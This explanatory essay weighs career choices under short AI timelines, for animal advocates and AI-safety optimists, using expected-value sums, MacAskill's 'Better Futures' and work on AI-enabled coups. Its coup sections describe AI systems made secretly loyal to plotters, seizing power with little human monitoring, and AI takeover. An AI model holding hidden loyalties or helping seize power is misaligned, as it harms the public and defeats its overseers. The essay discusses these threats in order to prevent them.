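The advocate may fit AI safety better than she thinks. A former campaigner for The Humane League, an animal charity, founded the Midas Project, which uses the same pressure tactics on AI companies that animal groups use on food companies. Dickens thinks that animal advocates have useful skills for a campaign to pause AI, and suspects, without much confidence, that joining one is the best thing they could do. The advocate wouldn't need two years of training to work as a campaigner, so she could do it even if she expects superintelligence very soon.

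If she wants to prevent human deaths, the case for switching to AI safety is the same as for anyone else with her skills. If she cares only about animals, it depends on whether aligned AI would be good for them. Suppose a future with aligned AI is worth 1 if it is good for animals and −1 if it is bad for them, and a takeover leaves no animals and is worth 0. If there is a 70 percent chance that aligned AI is good for animals, avoiding takeover is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chance is 30 percent, as Eckerström Liedholm estimates, avoiding takeover is worth −0.4, and safety work would make things worse for animals on average.

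This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two outcomes are equally extreme. If the bad one were only a tenth as bad as the good one is good, the 30 percent estimate would give 0.3 − 0.07, or 0.23. Few people care only about animals. Someone who also counts the eight billion people a takeover might kill would need to be very sure of a terrible future for animals before safety work looked harmful.

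Joining AI safety is her best option if she expects AI within a few years, can campaign or organise about as well there as she does now, and thinks an aligned AI would probably treat animals well without special effort.

### Staying, and choosing faster work

Staying in animal advocacy makes most sense if she expects AI to take decades, or thinks it so unpredictable that nobody can prepare for its effects on animals. James Öz, replying to Dickens, argued that if the world becomes very strange, animal campaigns probably won't have affected the outcome. If so, an advocate can make most of her difference in futures where AI comes late or changes less.

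She should still favour quick results, as *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris, 2025) suggests. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that AI makes company promises irrelevant, a cage-free promise due in two years has an 81 percent chance of still mattering by then, while one due in eight years has a 43 percent chance. She might therefore do more good by making companies keep existing promises than by winning new ones with distant deadlines.

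Opposing bans on cultivated meat is also good work for someone who stays. Moulange and McAuliffe recommend it whether or not AI speeds up the science, since companies can't sell a banned product however cheap it gets. This work requires experience with legislators and farm lobbies, which she may have and most AI specialists lack.

### Bringing animals into AI

Her third option is to work on AI as someone who knows about animals. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* lists several ways to do this, including talking to staff at AI companies, helping to put more text that takes animals seriously into training data, and representing animals in consultations on the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Vaintrob and West give the small example of asking companies to write "sentient beings" instead of "humans" in some of the principles they use to train their models.

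*Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* reports that Kevin Xia has proposed a debate on whether, for the sake of animals, it is better to work on the transition to AGI in general or on AI for animals in particular. On the invented scale above, if aligned AI has a 70 percent chance of being good for animals, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.004. If the risk of takeover is 20 percent, raising the chance that aligned AI is good for animals by one point adds 0.01 × 0.8 × 2, or 0.016. For the sake of animals alone, the advocate should therefore prefer general safety work only if she can lower the risk of takeover by more than four times as many points as she can raise the chance that aligned AI is good for animals.

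Nobody knows how many points either kind of work achieves. Far fewer people work on AI and animals, so she might make more difference there, but if Vaintrob and West are right about how quickly such efforts become obsolete, her work might make no difference. They support this work for people already well placed to do it and wouldn't move money to it from other promising projects.

This option therefore depends on more assumptions than the others. AI has to come soon enough that today's companies and laws still matter. Whatever she adds to current models has to carry over to later ones, and an AI's values have to influence farming more than competition does. She also needs a way to influence how models are trained, such as a friend who writes a company's training principles or a seat at a consultation. Without one, if timelines are short, she could spend most of the remaining time looking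 for someone to listen to her, and the supermarkets that promised her cage-free eggs by 2027 could miss their deadline in the meantime.

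## What one person could still change once superintelligence is aligned

An optimist about AI may doubt that their choice of career matters, because they think alignment will probably succeed and an aligned superintelligence will then do every job better than they could. If alignment will succeed whoever joins the field, one more safety worker adds little, which weakens the case for specialising. But if nobody can change anything once superintelligence arrives, all of a person's influence comes before then, and they should use it while they can.

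A person can use their influence early without working on AI, for example by handing out malaria bed nets next year. The argument counts mainly against plans whose benefits come late, such as building a reputation for the 2040s.

### When alignment would probably succeed anyway

One way to picture the effect of one more worker is an S-shaped curve, with total effort along the bottom and the chance of success, p, up the side. When people have made little effort, a bit more hardly helps. In the middle of the curve each extra worker makes a clear difference, and near the top there is little left to gain. The logistic curve has this shape:

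**p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−kx))**

Here x is effort, counted from the point where success is 50 percent likely, and k measures how much effort helps. Each extra unit of effort multiplies the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), by the same factor. The gain from a little more effort is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when success is 50 percent likely and 0.0475 when it is 5 or 95 percent likely. A worker therefore raises the chance of success about five times as much when it is 50 percent as when it is 5 or 95 percent.

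*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017, gives the example of a badly led project with odds of a million to one against success. Good advice might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to one, but the project would still almost certainly fail. The same fivefold improvement would raise another project's chance of success from 15 percent to about 47 percent.

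A tiny change can still matter if enough is at stake. If those million-to-one odds were humanity's odds of surviving, the advice would, in expectation, save about 32,000 of the eight billion people alive.

In the invented example of two careers, a typical safety worker saved 800 lives when the risk of takeover was 5 percent. The table shows what the same worker would achieve at other points on the curve.

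| Chance of avoiding takeover | p × (1 − p) | Expected lives saved by one more worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 170 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 800 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4,200 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 800 |
| 99.5% | 0.0050 | 80 |

The curve is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how the chance of success depends on effort, and a single discovery could make it jump. A forecast of 50 percent can also mislead, because some people give that figure when they think alignment is either easy, with a 95 percent chance of success, or very hard, with a 5 percent chance, and they can't tell which. In either case, one more worker saves 800 lives rather than the 4,200 the curve gives at 50 percent.

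Few people close to the work are as optimistic as the estimate in the last row of the table. In June 2026, Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours interviewed a researcher who thought that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. If the risk of takeover is 10 percent, which Hubinger would consider too low, the worker in the table saves about 1,500 lives.

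### An AI with ideal values

The claim that people would have nothing left to change is most convincing if the AI has *ideal values*, meaning the values people would hold if they were wiser and better informed and had plenty of time to think. Besides curing diseases on request, such an AI would work out how people should treat animals and correct moral mistakes its owners had missed, and anyone who disagreed with it would probably be wrong.

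An AI aligned only in the usual sense could fall far short of this. Companies have strong reasons to build that kind of AI, since customers pay for finished tasks. Trainers can also easily say which of two emails they prefer, but nobody knows how to score attempts to create a just society.

People with aligned AI might not ask it what is right, or might not act on the answer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, reports that a surprising number of early readers thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of creating a near-ideal future by asking and then acting on the answer, but Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that endless ethical reflection would lead them to give the money to a stranger, but few people would let that decide what they buy. Politicians mostly choose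 advisers who already share their outlook.

Reflection may not lead people to agree either. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people refuse to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two people who think only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kind of mind should have them.

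Another hope is that AI will make people so rich that they run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on others. Forethought finds only weak evidence for this in how today's rich behave. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income.

An AI with ideal values might leave little for anyone to improve. But someone would first have to decide whose values to idealise and how, and then persuade a company to build the AI. People who believe in such an AI therefore have a strong reason to work on its design now.

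### Who gives the orders

An AI that does whatever its user intends will also help a general carry out a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that AI more capable than people could let a small group seize power. The most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and *AI-enabled coups* argues that they could succeed even in an established democracy. A dictator now needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order. AI that could replace them would remove this check.

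People plotting a coup might have sole access to AI with superhuman skill in strategy, weapons design or hacking, or might make a widely used system secretly loyal to them. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Much of this is work for lawyers, auditors and officials, and they have to finish it before a coup becomes possible.

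A successful coup would also make an AI takeover easier, as a reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and would have few people left to monitor it. The two risks therefore overlap, and some safeguards help against both.

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Governments need their citizens' labour and taxes, which gives them a practical reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content. If AI does nearly all the work, that reason weakens, and people may gradually lose influence, which researchers call *gradual disempowerment*. Alignment doesn't prevent this, because every AI could obey its owner while competition between owners leads to a result that almost nobody wanted.

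An AI could refuse to help with a coup, but only if it cares about something besides obeying orders. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill discussed the danger of giving AI such values. An AI with no aims of its own would have no reason to seize power, and any sign of scheming would be a clear warning. But AI learns from text written by people with goals, so an AI without goals might pick up arbitrary ones in training. It might also learn that characters who obey any order tend to be psychopaths. MacAskill favours giving AI mild, widely shared aims, such as wanting power to stay divided, but says only experiments can show whether an AI with aims or one without them is safer.

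Some people who fear a catastrophe want power in very few hands, because one government may control dangerous technology more easily than many competing ones. MacAskill objects that a single ruler would probably have the wrong values, because ruthless people are more likely to reach the top and hear few honest objections once there. He would prefer a coalition of democracies to a project run by one country. If each of five democracies had an independent 20 percent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be only about 0.03 percent. The risks wouldn't be fully independent, because the same AI could help plotters in all five countries.

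MacAskill's interviewer, Robert Wiblin, said that such a coalition would have to suppress its competitors to stay in the lead, which seems likely to lead to a power grab. MacAskill admitted a huge tension, but thought the likely alternative was a project run by the US alone.

Someone who expects alignment to succeed may therefore do more good by preventing coups. Taylor gives a 76 percent chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power if AI arrives in 2027, so p × (1 − p) is 0.18, almost four times the figure for a 95 percent chance that alignment succeeds. If one more worker improves the odds by the same small proportion in both fields, work against coups raises the chance of success almost four times as much. But a dictator might leave most people alive, so someone who mainly wants to prevent deaths could still prefer alignment research.

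### How much room there is for improvement

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts the chance of avoiding extinction or AI takeover this century at about 80 percent, and the value of the future after that at about 10 percent of the best that people could feasibly achieve. If S is the first figure and F the second, the room for improving the future compares with the room for preventing catastrophe as follows:

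**S × (1 − F) ÷ [(1 − S) × F]**

With these numbers, the ratio is (0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1), or 36. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe. The ratio grows with the estimated chance of survival. If S is 95 percent and F is 5 percent, it is 361. This counts against the view that nothing important is left to do because AI will probably be aligned.

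The ratio compares the value of solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill thinks improving the future is probably harder than preventing a catastrophe and claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority. His estimate of F has also risen, from below 1 percent when he wrote an earlier book to between 5 and 10 percent now. If the chance of survival is 80 percent, that change reduces the ratio from about 400 to between 36 and 76.

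F is low because MacAskill compares the future with one that goes exceptionally well, perhaps with vast numbers of flourishing people across many galaxies. Someone who would be happy with a peaceful Earth free of disease and poverty might put F at 90 percent. The ratio would then be 0.44, and preventing catastrophe would have more than twice as much room for improvement as making the future better if we survive.

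### Problems that research may not solve in time

*Post-alignment problems* are the dangers that remain once AI does what its users intend. Besides coups and gradual disempowerment, they include terrorists making biological weapons, cruelty to animals or to AI systems that may be able to suffer, threats between rival powers, and honest moral mistakes. People who worry about these problems usually write a research agenda and seek funding for researchers to carry it out.

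Critics think this approach will fail if transformative AI arrives within ten years. Philosophers have made little progress on some similar questions in 300 years, and researchers can't tell how close they are to an answer. Solving one problem may also achieve little if another ruins the future anyway. Suppose a good future requires solving five problems, each with a 50 percent chance of being solved in time. The chance of success is about 3 percent, and a researcher who solved one of them would raise it only to about 6 percent. This calculation is too pessimistic if partial success is still worth a lot. A world that prevented coups but neglected animals would be much better than one that failed at both.

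The critics suggest four alternatives:

- **Study strategy:** look for work that would help with all the problems at once.
- **Pause AI:** stop building more capable systems until people know how to handle these problems.
- **Stop at human level:** build AI about as capable as people, use it to work on the problems, and go no further until it has solved them.
- **Teach AI philosophy:** steer superintelligence towards finding the right answers and acting on them.

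Studying strategy quickly becomes less useful, because people eventually have to choose a plan. The critics tentatively favour a pause. AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment, but they do very little about most of the other problems, so those problems have more need of the time a pause would provide. However, a global pause is hard to achieve, and it might not help much with problems that most people don't care about, such as the welfare of wild animals, which an aligned superintelligence could take more seriously than voters do.

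Stopping at human level also requires a pause at exactly the right moment. AI is likely to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so without preparation companies would probably build superintelligence first. One reader defended the plan because it would also reduce the risk of takeover by letting people test their methods of control on AI no smarter than themselves before they faced smarter AI.

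Teaching philosophy to AI is difficult because nobody knows how to mark the answers. Experts can tell Kant's work from an undergraduate's, but they may not agree on whether Kant is better than Hume. Finding the right answer also doesn't ensure that people will act on it. Factory farming continues even though most moral philosophers think it is wrong.

Optimists reply that a superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people. If human researchers can make progress on these problems, AI of human ability can too. This is a good argument for leaving slow theoretical research to AI, as long as people still have the power to act on what it finds. The argument applies much less to preventing coups, because a coup could happen before anyone asks the AI for advice. So a person with only a few years to work would probably do better to write rules against AI-assisted coups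 than to start a ten-year project in moral theory.

MacAskill also wants to postpone the hardest moral questions. He uses the word *viatopia* for a society that isn't ideal but can steer itself towards a future at least 90 percent as good as the best. Existential risk would be low, power would be widely shared and people would keep many options open. When Wiblin asked whether the idea was empty, MacAskill conceded that it was mainly a framework, but said it ruled some things out, such as training an AI to follow your favourite moral theory and then handing it control.

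### Votes, property, advice and argument

If power does stay widely shared, a person could still influence the future by voting, owning property, advising AI systems or persuading other people.

A **vote** would matter only as long as governments obeyed election results. They do so today partly because police officers and soldiers might refuse to serve a government that didn't. If AI did those jobs, whether a government could ignore an election would depend on the AI's instructions, which officials and companies would already have written. One voter's share of a decision would be as small as it is now, but the decisions could be much bigger, such as how to divide up other star systems.

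**Property** could give a small group surprising influence through trade. A multimillionaire who loves one kind of Roman coin can buy most of the surviving examples, because other collectors want the money more. Similarly, a minority that cares about *digital minds*, conscious beings that run on computers, could pay everyone else to treat them well. Trade works less well between groups that each want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. It also encourages extortion, since someone could build a cruel factory farm just to be paid to close it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that extortion is his biggest worry about a world of shared power and trade.

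If property and power will matter so much, an altruist might try to gain as much of both as possible before AI arrives. Forethought calculates the gain for someone who now holds a billionth of the world's power. If nobody else will ever come to share their values, increasing that power a hundredfold adds about a millionth of the value they could create by controlling everything. But if people's values tend to converge, and MacAskill's figures of 80 and 10 percent are right, the same person adds a millionth by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000, because 0.00001 × 0.1 is a millionth.

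Moorhouse and MacAskill think someone who devotes their life to the problem can do better than that. The typical safety worker in the invented example lowers the risk by only one in ten million, a hundredth of what is needed. But a typical person can't multiply their power a hundredfold either, so this comparison is about exceptional careers.

**Advice** on what AI should be like matters most while people are still deciding. MacAskill expects people to let AI make more and more of their decisions, and a handful of people at each leading company shape its character, including how it would respond to a constitutional crisis and what it tells millions of users about politics. As far as he knew in February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had teams for this and Google DeepMind didn't. One more person on a small team could have great influence, but few people can get such a job.

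An ordinary user is unlikely to think of an argument that a superintelligent AI has missed. The user's wishes could still matter, because an AI that serves people has to find out what they want. How much those wishes matter would depend on whether the AI serves everyone or only its owners.

**Moral argument** could also keep some value, even if AI argues better than any person. Workers and women won rights partly by organising and protesting. Chickens can't do that, and companies could design digital minds that never complain, so someone else has to speak up for them. Many people accept the case for vegetarianism and still eat meat, so persuasion alone isn't enough. But if minorities can trade for what they care about, an advocate only needs to get a small group to act. Advocates have more reason to start before the transition if early decisions about animals and digital minds will be hard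 to reverse.

### Whether early choices would last

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could let what people do now shape the far future, even though most political achievements fade or change within a few generations. For example, a world government that wanted its constitution to last forever could train an AI to understand it, put that AI in charge of the police and army, and store copies of the AI in several places. It could later reload the original to check whether the AI's successors still interpret the constitution in the same way. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle a dispute about the US constitution.

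Rulers who no longer die of old age could stay in power, and they could design new minds to share their values. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, outsiders might not be able to interfere, and whoever settles a system first could hold it indefinitely. Auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time.

A regime doesn't need all this technology at the start. A government that can keep power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period, and that this risk halves in each later one. Its chance of lasting forever is:

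**0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 81%**

If the risk stayed at 10 percent a decade instead, the regime would have almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. So the argument depends on rulers becoming safer faster than new threats appear. Past regimes haven't managed that for long, but none had soldiers that never disobey.

A reader of Forethought objected that the power to redesign minds should make the future less stable, because values could change faster than ever. That seems plausible if many people are free to experiment, but a dictator who controls the technology could use it to prevent change. Broad control therefore makes lock-in less likely and gives people more chances to correct early mistakes.

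MacAskill, of Forethought, personally estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, with extinction and AI takeover accounting for less than half of that third. His estimate depends on technologies that don't exist yet. If the effects of early choices soon fade instead, work done now loses much of its long-term value, but people could still change things after superintelligence arrives and would have less reason to hurry.

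### What work achieves in four outcomes

Someone who becomes confident about alignment doesn't have to leave AI safety, because the field also includes preventing coups and shaping the values of AI systems. The table compares this work with work in other fields, such as global health and animal advocacy.

| Outcome | What safety work achieves | What other work achieves |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Lowers the chance of this outcome beforehand. If it happens anyway, earlier work may at least have given the AI less harmful goals. | Helps people and animals until the takeover. |
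| Aligned AI under a few people | Alignment research prevents AI takeover but gives the rulers a reliable tool. Audits, laws and shared access make this outcome less likely. | Early benefits still count. Later ones depend on what the rulers allow. |
| Aligned AI under broad control | Alignment research helps to make this possible, but one more researcher adds little if success was already likely. Work on the values of AI can still improve later decisions. | AI replaces much health work. Advocates can still win votes, trade and speak up for animals and digital minds. |
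| Slow progress | Has most of its effect later, when the field is larger. Long training has time to pay off. | Keeps most of its value, including slow reforms and campaigns. |
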